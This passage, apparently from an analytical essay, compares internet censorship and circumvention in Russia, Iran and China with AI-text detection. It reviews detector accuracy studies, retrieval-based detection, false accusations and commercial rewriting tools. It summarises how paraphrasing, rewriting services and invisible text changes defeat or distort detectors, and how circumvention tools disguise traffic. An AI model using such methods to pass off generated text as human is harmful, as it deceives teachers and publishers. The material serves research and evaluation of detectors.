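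In late April, addresses belonging to Facebook, Twitter, the Russian search engine Yandex and the Russian social network VKontakte appeared on the national blocklist. The regulator removed them two hours later, The Moscow Times reported, while almost 18 million other addresses stayed on the list. This suggests that the regulator cared much more about some kinds of collateral damage than others, although the listing may have been a clerical error.

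The regulator also asked Google and Amazon to stop serving Telegram. Both companies ended domain fronting that same month, but Google's change does not appear to have been a response to this pressure. Tor's developers, the first to notice it according to the security newsletter Feisty Duck, saw it on 13 April, three days before the mass blocking began. Google had also given Signal a month's notice. The blocking may still have influenced Amazon, which announced its change later. Russia lifted the ban in June 2020.

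### Iran's throttling of unlisted protocols in 2013

In 2018, Russia blocked a growing list of addresses. Iran had tried the opposite approach in 2013, using an allowlist of protocols. Tschantz and colleagues found only one other censor that had used an allowlist, Tunisia in 2009.

Iran slowed unlisted protocols instead of blocking them. In measurements by Aryan and colleagues, file transfers over SSH, a protocol that administrators use to control remote servers, ran at about 15% of their normal speed. A flow disguised as random bytes, much like Tor's obfs2, nearly stopped after about 60 seconds.

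With the allowlist, censors didn't have to distinguish disguised traffic from other unfamiliar traffic, but it harmed anyone who relied on an unlisted protocol. Throttling also makes the damage less obvious, because a user can't easily tell a throttled connection from a bad one.

An allowlist with a weak test can let through traffic it was meant to block. In the same year, according to Fifield and colleagues, Psiphon got past a filter meant to admit only web traffic by putting the first few bytes of a web request in front of its own data. Tor's statistics show thousands of simultaneous bridge users in Iran from 2014 onwards, so the throttling probably did not continue in the same form.

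### Shutdowns and allowlists in 2025 and 2026

A government can also avoid the detection problem by cutting off nearly all traffic. Fifield cites an estimate by West that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries in 2015 and 2016 cost $2.4 billion in lost economic output, or about $30 million each. Deloitte estimates the loss at millions of dollars a day for every 10 million people, depending on how well connected the country is. The government bears only part of that loss, through lower tax revenue, interrupted services and public anger. According to a study cited by Wendzel and colleagues, several countries still used total shutdowns in 2023.

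In June 2025, during its war with Israel, Iran cut most of its population off from the global internet. Lantern lists two studies of this "stealth blackout" among the failures of domain fronting, which doesn't work if the user can't reach the front domain.

Since September 2025, Russian mobile operators have kept an allowlist of government-approved, mostly domestic services available during mobile internet shutdowns. By June 2026 Russians were going back to cash and paper maps, according to The Irish Times' *'Nothing works'* (2026), which attributes the shutdowns to the intelligence services. Even regional governors and pro-war reporters, who rarely criticise the state, complained. *Россия катится в каменный век* (2026) ("Russia is sliding into the Stone Age"), from the Russian technology site CNews, reported that people were spending less and less time online because of throttling and blocking.

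This allowlist reduces the damage that the government minds most. In 2018 the regulator had to rush to take Yandex off its blocklist. With an allowlist, Yandex stays available from the start, and the harm falls on services that the government considers less important. The allowlist also removes the kind of protection that fronting depended on, because a circumvention tool would have to hide behind an approved service, and most of those belong to companies that the Russian government can give orders to.

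Russia has also gone beyond filtering in its dispute with Telegram. In July 2026 its security service, the FSB, charged Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in absentia with assisting terrorist activity, according to Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026). Russians have kept using messengers despite the renewed blocks. In June, advertisers were increasing their Telegram budgets because the competition authority, which had declared such advertising illegal, had not yet begun to fine them, according to CNews' *Блокировки нипочем. Рекламодатели увеличивают бюджеты в Telegram* (2026). In October, CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reported that WhatsApp's audience on Android phones was growing for the first time since the blocks began, and that Telegram's was keeping pace.

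### The "collateral freedom" thesis

In 2013 Robinson and colleagues surveyed 1,175 Chinese internet users for a report called *Collateral Freedom*. The most popular circumvention tool was GoAgent, an early tool for domain fronting through Google. According to Fifield and colleagues, 35% of respondents had used it in the previous month, compared with 29% for paid VPNs and 2.9% for Tor. Robinson and colleagues argued that tools should hide behind technologies the censor regards as economically or politically indispensable, because the censor will not block them.

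The survey is good evidence that many people used GoAgent, but it can't show why the government had not blocked it. About a year later, China blocked all of Google, and GoAgent with it. Perhaps Google had never been indispensable to China, or had stopped being so as domestic services improved. But if we judge what is indispensable only by what the censor leaves open, no block could disprove the thesis that censors spare indispensable services. We need a separate measure, such as how many businesses depend on a service and whether a domestic substitute exists.

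With that correction, the thesis explains several cases well. Four governments left google.com open for 18 months while Signal disguised its traffic as connections to that site. China has never blocked GitHub for more than a few days. The Great Firewall applied its rules against random-looking traffic only to certain addresses; applying them everywhere would have blocked an estimated 0.6% of ordinary connections.

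The thesis fails when the censor finds a way to avoid the damage, as Cyberoam did by combining two features, or when the company whose service protects the tool withdraws that protection, as Google and Amazon did. It also fails when the government accepts the damage. In the model from the theory section, a government that comes to see missed circumvention as more harmful will block traffic that is less likely to be circumvention, and a shutdown is the extreme case. Wars and protests can cause this change quickly, so a service that was safe from blocking for years may not be safe in a crisis. Fifield therefore recommends asking what a censor would have to do to block a tool, and what it would have to give up, instead of calling the tool unblockable.

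These conclusions rest on only a few cases, which are not independent. GoAgent, meek and Signal all relied on Google, and the Telegram block hit the same two cloud companies that ended fronting. Most explanations of motive are guesses, including those of why China blocked Google and why Google changed its policy. Many of the accounts come from people with a stake in the outcome, such as the developers of meek and Signal.

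The best-known cases may be unrepresentative too. An outage that stops people from buying train tickets makes the news, but nobody writes about it when officials consider blocking a cloud provider and decide against it. The record therefore probably understates how often the fear of collateral damage has protected a tool. Small blocks that harm few people also leave little trace, which hides cases where the censor accepted the damage.

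## What the censorship evidence predicts for AI detection, and where the comparison fails

The evidence on censorship supports six predictions about AI detection. They are only about technique, because the two contests differ morally. Censorship keeps people from reading and speaking freely, while a teacher who checks essays for AI use usually has a legitimate reason, so it may be admirable to hide from a censor even though it would be dishonest to hide from a teacher.

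### Six predictions

With hindsight, almost any outcome fits the story of an arms race, so each prediction comes with a result that would refute it.

1. Accuracy reported on balanced test sets will overstate precision in use. When Wails (2024) lowered the share of circumvention flows from 50% to 0.1%, an established detector's precision fell from 97% to 3%. False alarms may also become more frequent outside the original test. A detector that measured only randomness had a false-positive rate of about 0.3% in the 2015 study by Wang and colleagues, but 6% when Wails rebuilt it and ran it on more varied traffic. The prediction fails if checks against known authorship show that detectors are as precise in use as in balanced tests.

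2. Fingerprints will catch imitators but not those who run the genuine software. Houmansadr and colleagues (2013) easily recognised imitations of Skype, whereas the flows that Wails had most trouble detecting were Snowflake's genuine web connections to its broker. A website should therefore recognise a script that pretends to be a browser more easily than an agent that operates a real, up-to-date one. The agent's behaviour may still give it away, as meek's many small packets did. A handshake or browser setting that reliably separated agents from people using the same browser would refute the prediction. It has no clear equivalent for text.

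3. Cheap tests and exemptions will do most of the deployed work. Wu and colleagues (2023) found that the Great Firewall judged a connection by a single packet and let it through if it met any of five simple conditions. The condition that recognised web protocols was largely redundant, since most such traffic would have met another one, but it may have saved the firewall from running slower tests on most connections. Websites would similarly sort most visitors by address or declared name. If detailed analysis of behaviour decides most cases instead, the prediction is wrong. It is weaker for text, because a classifier can process a whole essay cheaply.

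4. Evidence accumulated over a lasting identity will beat single verdicts, and evaders will turn to short-lived identities. Wails eliminated false alarms by combining at most 38 flows per server, and recommended short-lived servers as a defence. For AI, the lasting identity could be an account, an author or an address. The first half fails if detectors repeat the same errors so often that judging a whole account is no more accurate than judging one item. The second half fails if evaders keep their old accounts even where detectors judge accounts as a whole.

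5. Detection will reach as far as the detector can bear the collateral damage. Wu and colleagues found that the firewall blocked random-looking traffic only to certain data centres, which spared most ordinary connections. A site that depends on human customers should therefore admit doubtful visitors more readily than one with little to lose. To test this fairly, researchers have to estimate an operator's losses before they look at its policy. The prediction is wrong if operators with much to lose are as strict as the others.

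6. Evaders will repair a published fingerprint, so each advantage will be temporary. Three developers changed their tools within a day of learning from Wu and colleagues how to get past the firewall's rules. Evaders' advantages should be temporary too, although this one lasted more than a year. A fingerprint that still identified most of the same evaders a year after publication, despite their efforts to remove it, would count against the prediction.

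### Marks and logs at the source

Unlike a censor, an AI provider produces the text it wants to recognise, so it can add a watermark or keep a copy. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed searching the stored copies to recognise a text even after someone has reworded it. The method, called *retrieval*, has four steps:

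1. The provider stores every output of its model and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. When someone submits a text for checking, the provider converts it in the same way.
3. The provider measures the similarity between the new vector and each stored one, and keeps the highest score.
4. If that score is above a chosen threshold, the provider reports that its model wrote the text.

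If *v* is the vector of the submitted text and *s*ᵢ that of the *i*-th stored output, the score is

score = maxᵢ (*v* · *s*ᵢ) / (|*v*| |*s*ᵢ|)

An exact copy scores 1, and rewording lowers the score. A lower threshold catches text that has been reworded more heavily, but it also flags more human text that happens to resemble a stored output. Krishna and colleagues got better results from an older search method, BM25, which looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

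They tested retrieval on two collections of 15 million AI-generated passages, one based on books and the other on Wikipedia. They reworded 2,000 passages with a paraphrasing program and set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of human texts. It detected 97% of the reworded book passages and 80% of the Wikipedia ones. With only 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to search for, it found fewer than a quarter, but the share it found levelled off at about 50 tokens.

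A larger database contains more accidental matches. As the Wikipedia collection grew from 1 million to 15 million passages, recall fell from 90% to 80%, while for books it fell by only one percentage point. Krishna and colleagues estimated that a popular chatbot would add almost two billion outputs a year. If recall kept falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase, it would be about 63% for Wikipedia text and 95% for books at that size. This is a rough extrapolation. A teacher could also limit the search to outputs from the weeks when students were working on an assignment.

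Storage should not be an obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT produced about a trillion tokens a month in 2023, which would fit on a 5-terabyte portable hard disk.

The base rate still matters. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, retrieval would be no more precise than the essay detector in the theory section. But a provider could reduce false alarms by setting a much stricter threshold, and retrieval would still find every unaltered copy. Some false alarms would remain because models sometimes reproduce famous human texts, such as the Gettysburg Address. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the model's training data to identify these cases.

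They also say that the impossibility proof of Sadasivan and colleagues does not apply to retrieval. This is more accurate than their claim, in the same passage, that retrieval contradicts the result. The proof limits detectors that judge by the text alone, and a provider with a log also knows what its model has written.

Retrieval can be evaded. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites an experiment in which five rounds of automatic rewording reduced retrieval's accuracy by 75%. It is unclear whether the search missed text that still had the same meaning or the rewording had destroyed that meaning.

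Privacy is another difficulty, because even a yes-or-no answer may reveal that a passage appeared in someone else's conversation. Srinivasan (2024) points out in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that the provider would have to keep all outputs indefinitely, although some services let users opt out of storage.

Retrieval and watermarks also need the provider's cooperation, and each provider can recognise only its own model's text. Someone who runs a downloaded open model leaves no log with its developer and can switch off a watermark. Source-based detection weakens the prediction that every advantage is temporary, because an evader can't remove an entry from the provider's log. But this holds only for providers that cooperate, and an evader can use a different model.

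### Wrongful accusations

A censor that blocks too much soon gets complaints from banks, businesses and officials. But a student wrongly accused of using AI may lose a grade or a degree, while the school and the company that sells the detector may lose very little.

This changes the threshold for acting in the cost model from the theory section. Suppose a false accusation does ten times as much harm as a missed AI essay, but the school bears only a tenth of the harm from a false accusation. The school should act only if the probability of AI use is above 91% when everyone's losses count, but it would act above 50% if it counted only its own.

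The prediction about collateral damage implies that schools will tolerate more false alarms than shopping sites, which can lose a sale when they turn a person away. Srinivasan argues that even a 1% false-positive rate is probably too high for education. A school may become more careful if students can appeal or sue, because its mistakes then do it more harm.

### Public detectors, closed networks and adaptable agents

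Outsiders can learn the Great Firewall's rules only through slow experiments. A 2013 paper on measuring Tor censorship, summarised by Lantern, describes the contest between Tor and the firewall as highly asymmetric because Tor's code and designs are public while the firewall is a black box.

Public AI-text detectors reverse the asymmetry. Anyone can submit a text and see the result at once, while the makers of rewriting tools can keep their methods secret. Evaders should therefore find and fix weaknesses in their methods faster than circumvention developers could.

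Srinivasan warns that trial and error can also defeat public watermark detectors, and suggests charging for each query to limit it. Retrieval needs a log that only the provider has, so the provider can restrict searches to verified teachers and watch for repeated attempts. But restricting a detector also makes it harder for an accused student to check the result.

The owner of a closed network can avoid much of the detection problem by admitting only users on an approved list. Governments have tried similar restrictions, in Iran in 2013 and in Russia since 2025, but a country that blocks unfamiliar traffic harms its own economy. A company loses nothing by keeping strangers out of a system meant only for its employees. It still has to make sure that permitted users have not handed their accounts to AI agents.

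Agents may also respond to blocks faster than people do. People needed about ten weeks to find a way past the firewall's rules against random-looking traffic. An AI agent that meets an obstacle may try another approach during the same visit, without waiting for its developer. But it can change its clicks and timing more easily than the address or browser its developer gave it. Many agents running on the same model may also choose the same workaround, which would create a new fingerprint.

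### The dispute over structural advantage

*Censorship Resistance as a Side-Effect* (Tan and Sherr, 2014) argues that the censor has the advantage because a state controls the communication infrastructure dissidents depend on. According to Lantern's summary, the paper argues that no series of repairs to dedicated circumvention tools can overcome this advantage. It proposes a general-purpose encrypted platform that businesses would also use, so that a censor would have to block all of its traffic or none.

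Later accounts support the premise. ChinaFile's *The Future of the Locknet* describes relatively few exchange points between China's network and the outside world, and notes that outsiders lack this kind of physical access. The blog post *GFW Technical Review 14* adds that the firewall can learn from all cross-border traffic, while tool developers have no comparable data and can't inspect the classifier they are trying to evade.

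Yet many tools keep working. In January 2023, Outline's developers told Wu and colleagues that the number of servers sharing usage data had doubled since they added a countermeasure the previous October. Another service said it had gone from completely blocked in Iran to serving 850,000 users a day there after adopting Outline's countermeasure. These figures come from the services themselves, and failed tools are less likely to report their numbers. Still, they show that a countermeasure can restore access for large numbers of people.

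Glavin and Sherr describe a trade-off in *Inadvertent Censorship-Resistance*. A censor that can recognise a dedicated circumvention tool can block it with little collateral damage, but the tool's developers are well equipped to respond. A general-purpose platform is harder to block without collateral damage, but also slower to change. The platform they examine, libp2p, was still too small in 2023 to offer much protection. Its best-known application had about 258,000 users over three months, so a government could probably have blocked it without much damage.

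Censors can also act before a technology becomes indispensable. Glavin and Sherr point out that China blocked an extension that encrypts the names of requested sites while the extension was still early in its development. China left HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol that most sites already used, largely unblocked.

Tan and Sherr are right about the censor's power. A government can cut the connection altogether, and no circumvention tool can do anything comparable. But they overstate what follows, because a censor that wants to keep the internet running can't use all of its power. When censors have held back in this way, repairs to circumvention tools have worked repeatedly, sometimes for more than a year.

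Applied to AI, this argument implies that whoever controls what the evader needs has the advantage. A website's owner controls the server that an agent wants to use and can demand a login or block the agent. An AI provider controls its own model but not its competitors'. A school that receives a finished essay controls neither the model nor the student's computer, so it lacks this advantage unless it changes the assignment, for example by having students write under supervision.

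## AI-text detectors: controlled tests and use in schools and publishing

A school that receives a finished essay often has only the wording as evidence of whether AI wrote it. Some AI-text detectors measure how predictable the wording is, while others are trained on labelled examples to recognize AI text.

Predictability is a clue because a language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually picking one of the likelier ones. Its output therefore tends to look predictable to other language models. The usual measure is *perplexity*. If a model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

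perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model gave each word about a 1 in 20 chance. The detector flags a text whose perplexity is below a threshold. Simple human prose with a small vocabulary also has a low perplexity, so the detector may flag it. Binoculars, an open detector, allows for unusual subject matter by dividing the perplexity by a second score, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions are according to another model.

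Trained classifiers can use any feature that separates the human and AI texts in their training examples. Pangram, a commercial detector, is one such classifier, built on a neural network. Its developers, Emi and Spero (2024), reduce false alarms through hard negative mining. They run the network on a large collection of human texts, find the ones it wrongly flags, and retrain it on those texts together with AI texts written to match them. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that current detectors respond largely to traces of instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

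### Tests of commercial detectors

The strongest evidence in favour of detectors comes from economists at the University of Chicago with no financial interest in the products. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and had four AI models each write a match for every passage. The table shows the errors at a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the range over the four models.

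| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| RoBERTa (open) | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 output, flagged nearly everything, so its low miss rate means little. Pangram's lowest AUROC for any model and type of text was 0.998. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound implies that the total variation distance between human and AI text was at least 0.93, so the two barely overlapped in this test.

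If a detector flags none of 1,992 human passages, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.15%. The collection also contained no student essays. Very short texts were harder to classify, and Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews of under 50 words.

The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on the detector versions available in June 2026. It used 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by 99 well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. When three AI models wrote passages from a short, plain request, each detector missed at most two of 297. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages overall and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

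In the largest test of false alarms, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*) ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. Pangram flagged one, a false-positive rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval up to 0.11%).

Results on students' own writing are also good, though the samples are smaller. Reagle's *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* reports that Pangram flagged none of 278 reading responses that students had written for a communication course before ChatGPT's release. In Isley and colleagues' admissions data, Pangram labelled at least one essay as AI-written for 0.3% of pre-ChatGPT applicants, and GPTZero did so with high confidence for 0.8%.

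If a detector's false-positive rate is 0.02%, a flag is strong evidence even when AI text is rare. If one text in a thousand is AI-written and recall is 80%, precision is 80%, compared with 7% for the essay detector in the theory section. But if the actual false-positive rate is at the top of the confidence interval, precision is only 42%. Even 5,000 human texts are too few to establish a detector's precision when AI text is this rare.

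### Rewritten text and new models

Pangram rarely labelled human text as AI in these tests, but the share of AI text it missed varied widely. Nakajima and Mizuno also had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite PNAS abstracts, and sent Pangram 400 rewrites from each version. It labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from 2026. Its miss rate also varied by field, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences.

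To find out why new models are harder to detect, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on rewrites by the same model version they were checking typically caught 99.9% of that version's rewrites. Detectors trained only on earlier versions from the same company still caught more than 85% for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer. The vocabulary of these two models also differed most from that of their predecessors.

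Similarly, Tor's list of ciphers stopped matching Firefox's because Firefox had changed. A new model's word choices can differ from the old one's without OpenAI or Meta trying to evade detectors. The problem also occurs in reverse. Detectors trained on three of OpenAI's latest models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites, so an institution that updates its detector for a new model can lose the ability to recognise an old one that people still use.

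Newer models were generally no harder to detect. Among the 23 versions, Pangram's miss rate had no statistically significant relation to release date, and GPT-5 was the easiest to detect. The results show no steady progress towards AI text that is indistinguishable from human text, though they don't rule out that it will eventually exist.

Detectors also miss more AI text when the AI has reworded a human draft. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a benchmark from 1,800 human texts and four small open models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best two of five open detectors caught 91% and 94% of text that the models had written from scratch, but only 31% and 15% of human text that the models had reworded. When a model reworded its own text, the same detectors caught 78% and 83%. Detection rates for text written from scratch are therefore a poor guide to how often a detector will recognise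 a human draft that AI has polished.

Predictability also seems to be a weaker clue for some newer models. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested Binoculars and another predictability-based detector on passages from American government texts and AI versions of them. For versions by 2026 models, the AUROCs were 0.37 and 0.39, worse than guessing. The researchers had asked for exaggerated "AI-style" prose, so ordinary output might give a different result.

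### False alarms in open detectors

Free detectors falsely flagged human writing much more often than commercial ones. Park and colleagues ran 13 open detectors at their standard settings on manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT's release. Binoculars flagged almost none, while four simple detectors based on word statistics flagged at least 99.8%. Fast-DetectGPT, one of the most popular research detectors, flagged 25% of the original manuscripts and 32% after professional editors corrected them. The study did not include commercial detectors, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

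Changes that a reader cannot see can make detectors flag human writing as AI-generated. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set nine open detectors to flag about 1% of unaltered human texts, then made trivial changes to the texts that were invisible on the page. One of the detectors, Binoculars, then flagged 62% of them, and two simpler detectors flagged 81% and 98%. On a second collection of altered human texts, Binoculars flagged 31% and the two simpler detectors flagged all of them.

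According to the paper, earlier studies usually altered only the AI text and left the human text unchanged. In such a test, a detector that reacts to the alteration itself seems to improve, even though it would also flag human text altered in the same way. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of altered human texts as AI-written when it used an older language model, but 99.9% when it used a newer one that made it more accurate on unaltered text.

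Most of this damage is easy to prevent. When Shill and Nandi cleaned the text before checking it, the worst detector's false-positive rate fell from 98% back to 1%. They did not test commercial detectors, whose makers may already clean their input, or measure how often such changes occur in the work students submit.

The first prediction was that accuracy on balanced test sets would overstate precision in use. Results from open detectors support it, since a threshold that flags 1% of one collection can flag most of another. The false alarms that Visokay and colleagues found on old multilingual web pages also support it. The prediction has mostly failed for commercial detectors on ordinary English prose. Their false-positive rates stayed low on old abstracts and student writing that had not been part of a balanced benchmark. The benchmarks did overstate their recall, but recall affects precision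 much less than the false-positive rate does.

### Are flags on recent abstracts false alarms?

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) seems to contradict the low false-positive rates. The study ran Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged 14.9% of 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. If people had written all of these abstracts without AI, both detectors would be unfit to judge anyone's work.

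But neither detector flagged any of 306 abstracts from the same four fields from 2013 to 2015. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1%, which would produce about three false alarms among the recent abstracts, whereas Pangram flagged about 50 of them.

Differences in style between fields do not explain the increase either. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts and only 2% of those in chemistry, but it flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts. If the recent flags were false alarms caused by the style of the humanities, theologians' own style would have had to change a great deal in ten years.

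AI use is the more likely explanation for the flags. Nakajima and Mizuno cite estimates for 2024 that AI had altered at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts and up to 22% of computer science papers. Researchers may also have picked up phrases from the AI text they read, which would make some flags false alarms. Nobody can calculate the share of false alarms without knowing how each abstract was written, and Karr and colleagues call the figures flag rates, not false-positive rates.

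Their objection is stronger for edited text. They had an AI model improve the prose of every abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The error rate depends on a school's rules as well as on the detector, because these flags would count as false accusations if the school allows AI help with language, and the unflagged abstracts would count as misses if it forbids all AI. However, they told the model to rewrite the prose, so the experiment does not show how often a detector would flag a student who used AI only to correct grammar.

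### The market for rewriting tools

Makers of rewriting tools promise to get AI text past detectors. Public leaderboards now compare 11 to 14 of these tools every month and publish the rewritten texts and the scores that five to seven commercial detectors gave them.

Wang, Zhu and Chen analyzed the October 2026 round of one leaderboard, in which 11 commercial tools each rewrote 33 AI texts. On average, seven detectors gave the least successful tool's output a 13% probability of being human and the most successful tool's output a 96% probability.

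The tools also introduced errors. Twenty of the source texts contained a number, a name or a passage in quotation marks. Each tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of these texts. Most of the changes were to quoted passages, many of which were sample phrases that could be reworded without making the text false. Ten of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one number or name in a fifth or more of the texts. A program checked for these changes, and the rates are imprecise because there were only 20 texts. Still, a teacher can check a figure or quotation against the original source without a detector.

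Tests give conflicting results on how well rewriting tools help AI text evade detection. In Jabarian and Imas's experiment, GPTZero missed about half or more of the AI passages in most categories after a commercial tool had rewritten them, but Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. When Karr and colleagues rewrote AI texts with a different tool, Pangram and GPTZero each detected about 4% or less of them. However, that tool ranked last in the October leaderboard that Wang, Zhu and Chen analyzed. The tests used different texts, detectors and perhaps settings, so comparing them can't show whether the detectors had caught up.

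This market fits reasonably well with the prediction that evaders will repair a published fingerprint, making each advantage temporary. A tool that defeats the leading detectors in one test may fail in another within months, and vendors keep replacing their detectors. Only weeks after Nakajima and Mizuno tested a version of Pangram, the company retired it. The evidence would be stronger if someone had followed the same tools and detectors over a year.

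People who use AI text often make no effort to disguise it. In June 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, Pangram detected all 297 passages that Epoch AI had requested with plain prompts. The prediction concerns evaders who are trying to remove a fingerprint, so this result does not contradict it. But it means that a detector can remain useful against careless users for years while its success against people who pay for rewriting tools rises and falls.

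### Non-native writers

The best-known criticism of AI-text detectors is that they discriminate against people writing in a second language. In the 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, detectors often flagged essays by non-native speakers but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes this study, reports that false alarms increased significantly when the researchers simplified the American essays' vocabulary. This is good evidence that those detectors were reacting to limited vocabulary.

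Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, answered that its own detector showed a significant difference between the two groups only in texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Isley and colleagues provide more independent support than this vendor's claim. Using pre-ChatGPT essays, they found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, more often than others. But there were so few false alarms in total that they could easily have missed a small difference.

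The newer results do not refute the 2023 study, because they concern other detectors or later versions. Park and colleagues found that the false-positive rate on non-native manuscripts ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. A school therefore can't assume that one detector is fair because another did well. There is less evidence about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports only anecdotes of people and detectors mistaking autistic writers' styles for AI.

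Even if a detector makes no mistakes, a ban on AI will still hurt non-native speakers more if they use AI to polish their English more often than native speakers do. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants in 2025, compared with 39% of domestic applicants.

### Detectors in schools and publishing

Schools adopted AI-text detectors before they were accurate enough to justify accusing anyone. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and warned users not to rely mainly on it. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, in OpenAI's own test, the detector recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, if one essay in ten had been AI-written, about three-quarters of the essays it flagged would have been human-written. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its "low rate of accuracy". By then,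 Turnitin had announced that its own detector had checked 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023).

A teaching centre cited in *Reflective Practice*, a page from the City University of New York, calculated that a 1% false-positive rate on 22.35 million first-year college essays would produce 223,500 false flags a year. This assumes that people wrote every essay and that colleges check them all. At Pangram's false-positive rate on PNAS abstracts, the figure would be about 4,500. *Reflective Practice* also quotes a joint task force of American writing teachers, which warned that false accusations may "disproportionately affect marginalized groups".

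Wrongful accusations are hard to count because a disputed text rarely comes with proof of who wrote it. A student may have drafts or a version history, but not having them doesn't prove guilt. A score from the detector Pangram doesn't prove authorship either, though its scores have already had public consequences. Requarth's *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* notes that Pangram flagged a novel that the publisher Hachette cancelled, and criticises the company's chief executive for using the detector to accuse journalists by name.

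Estimating how common AI text is requires less certainty than accusing an author. Researchers who ran Pangram on 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 found AI text in more than 9%, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 0.11% of human articles, only about 200 of the more than 16,000 flags would be false. Those errors would hardly change the overall estimate, but the journalists who wrote the 200 articles could be wrongly accused. Requarth also notes that four of the researchers worked for Pangram.

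People still suspect AI use when they have no detector. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. The officers' AUROC was only 0.70, and they gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written. Their office did not run a detector, yet after the researchers adjusted for other differences between applicants, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission. A school that gives up its detector may therefore end up with many unspoken suspicions, based on worse evidence, in place of a few documented accusations.

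The AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram more openly. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, it announced that it would reject 178 submissions (18.4%) without review. For another 123, it asked for evidence that people had contributed substantially. If the detector's false-alarm rate were no higher for position papers than for the PNAS abstracts, it would wrongly flag about one paper or fewer in roughly 970 submissions. But position papers are a different kind of text, and a flag can't show how much of the thinking came from the authors. The request for evidence serves the same purpose as a firewall's active probe, which checks a suspected server before the firewall blocks it.

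The prediction about collateral damage is that institutions that lose little from a false accusation should be less careful. NeurIPS loses little by wrongly rejecting one paper, while the author may lose months of work. Yet the conference checked the detector for false positives before acting and let authors reply in the less certain cases. The vendors seem cautious too. Pangram missed four in five of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites while flagging one human abstract in 5,000. This is possibly because publicity about false accusations would drive customers away, which would fit the prediction. However, none of these studies compared institutions' policies with what the institutions stood to lose, so the prediction remains untested.

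The prediction that combining evidence over time works better than relying on single verdicts also remains largely untested for text. Combining evidence could help most with the AI text that detectors miss. Suppose a detector flags 20% of a model's essays and 0.02% of human ones. If its errors were independent, then over ten essays it would flag at least one from 89% of students who always used that model, but from 0.2% of students who never used AI. In practice, if a student keeps using the same model, the detector may miss each essay for the same reason.

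Acting on a flag from any one test is also risky when the tests are less precise. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and 11.9% of human abstracts were flagged by at least one. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%. None of the researchers tested whether judging all of a writer's work together is more accurate than judging a single text. The second half of the prediction, that evaders will switch to short-lived identities, hardly applies to students, because they have to submit every essay under the same name.

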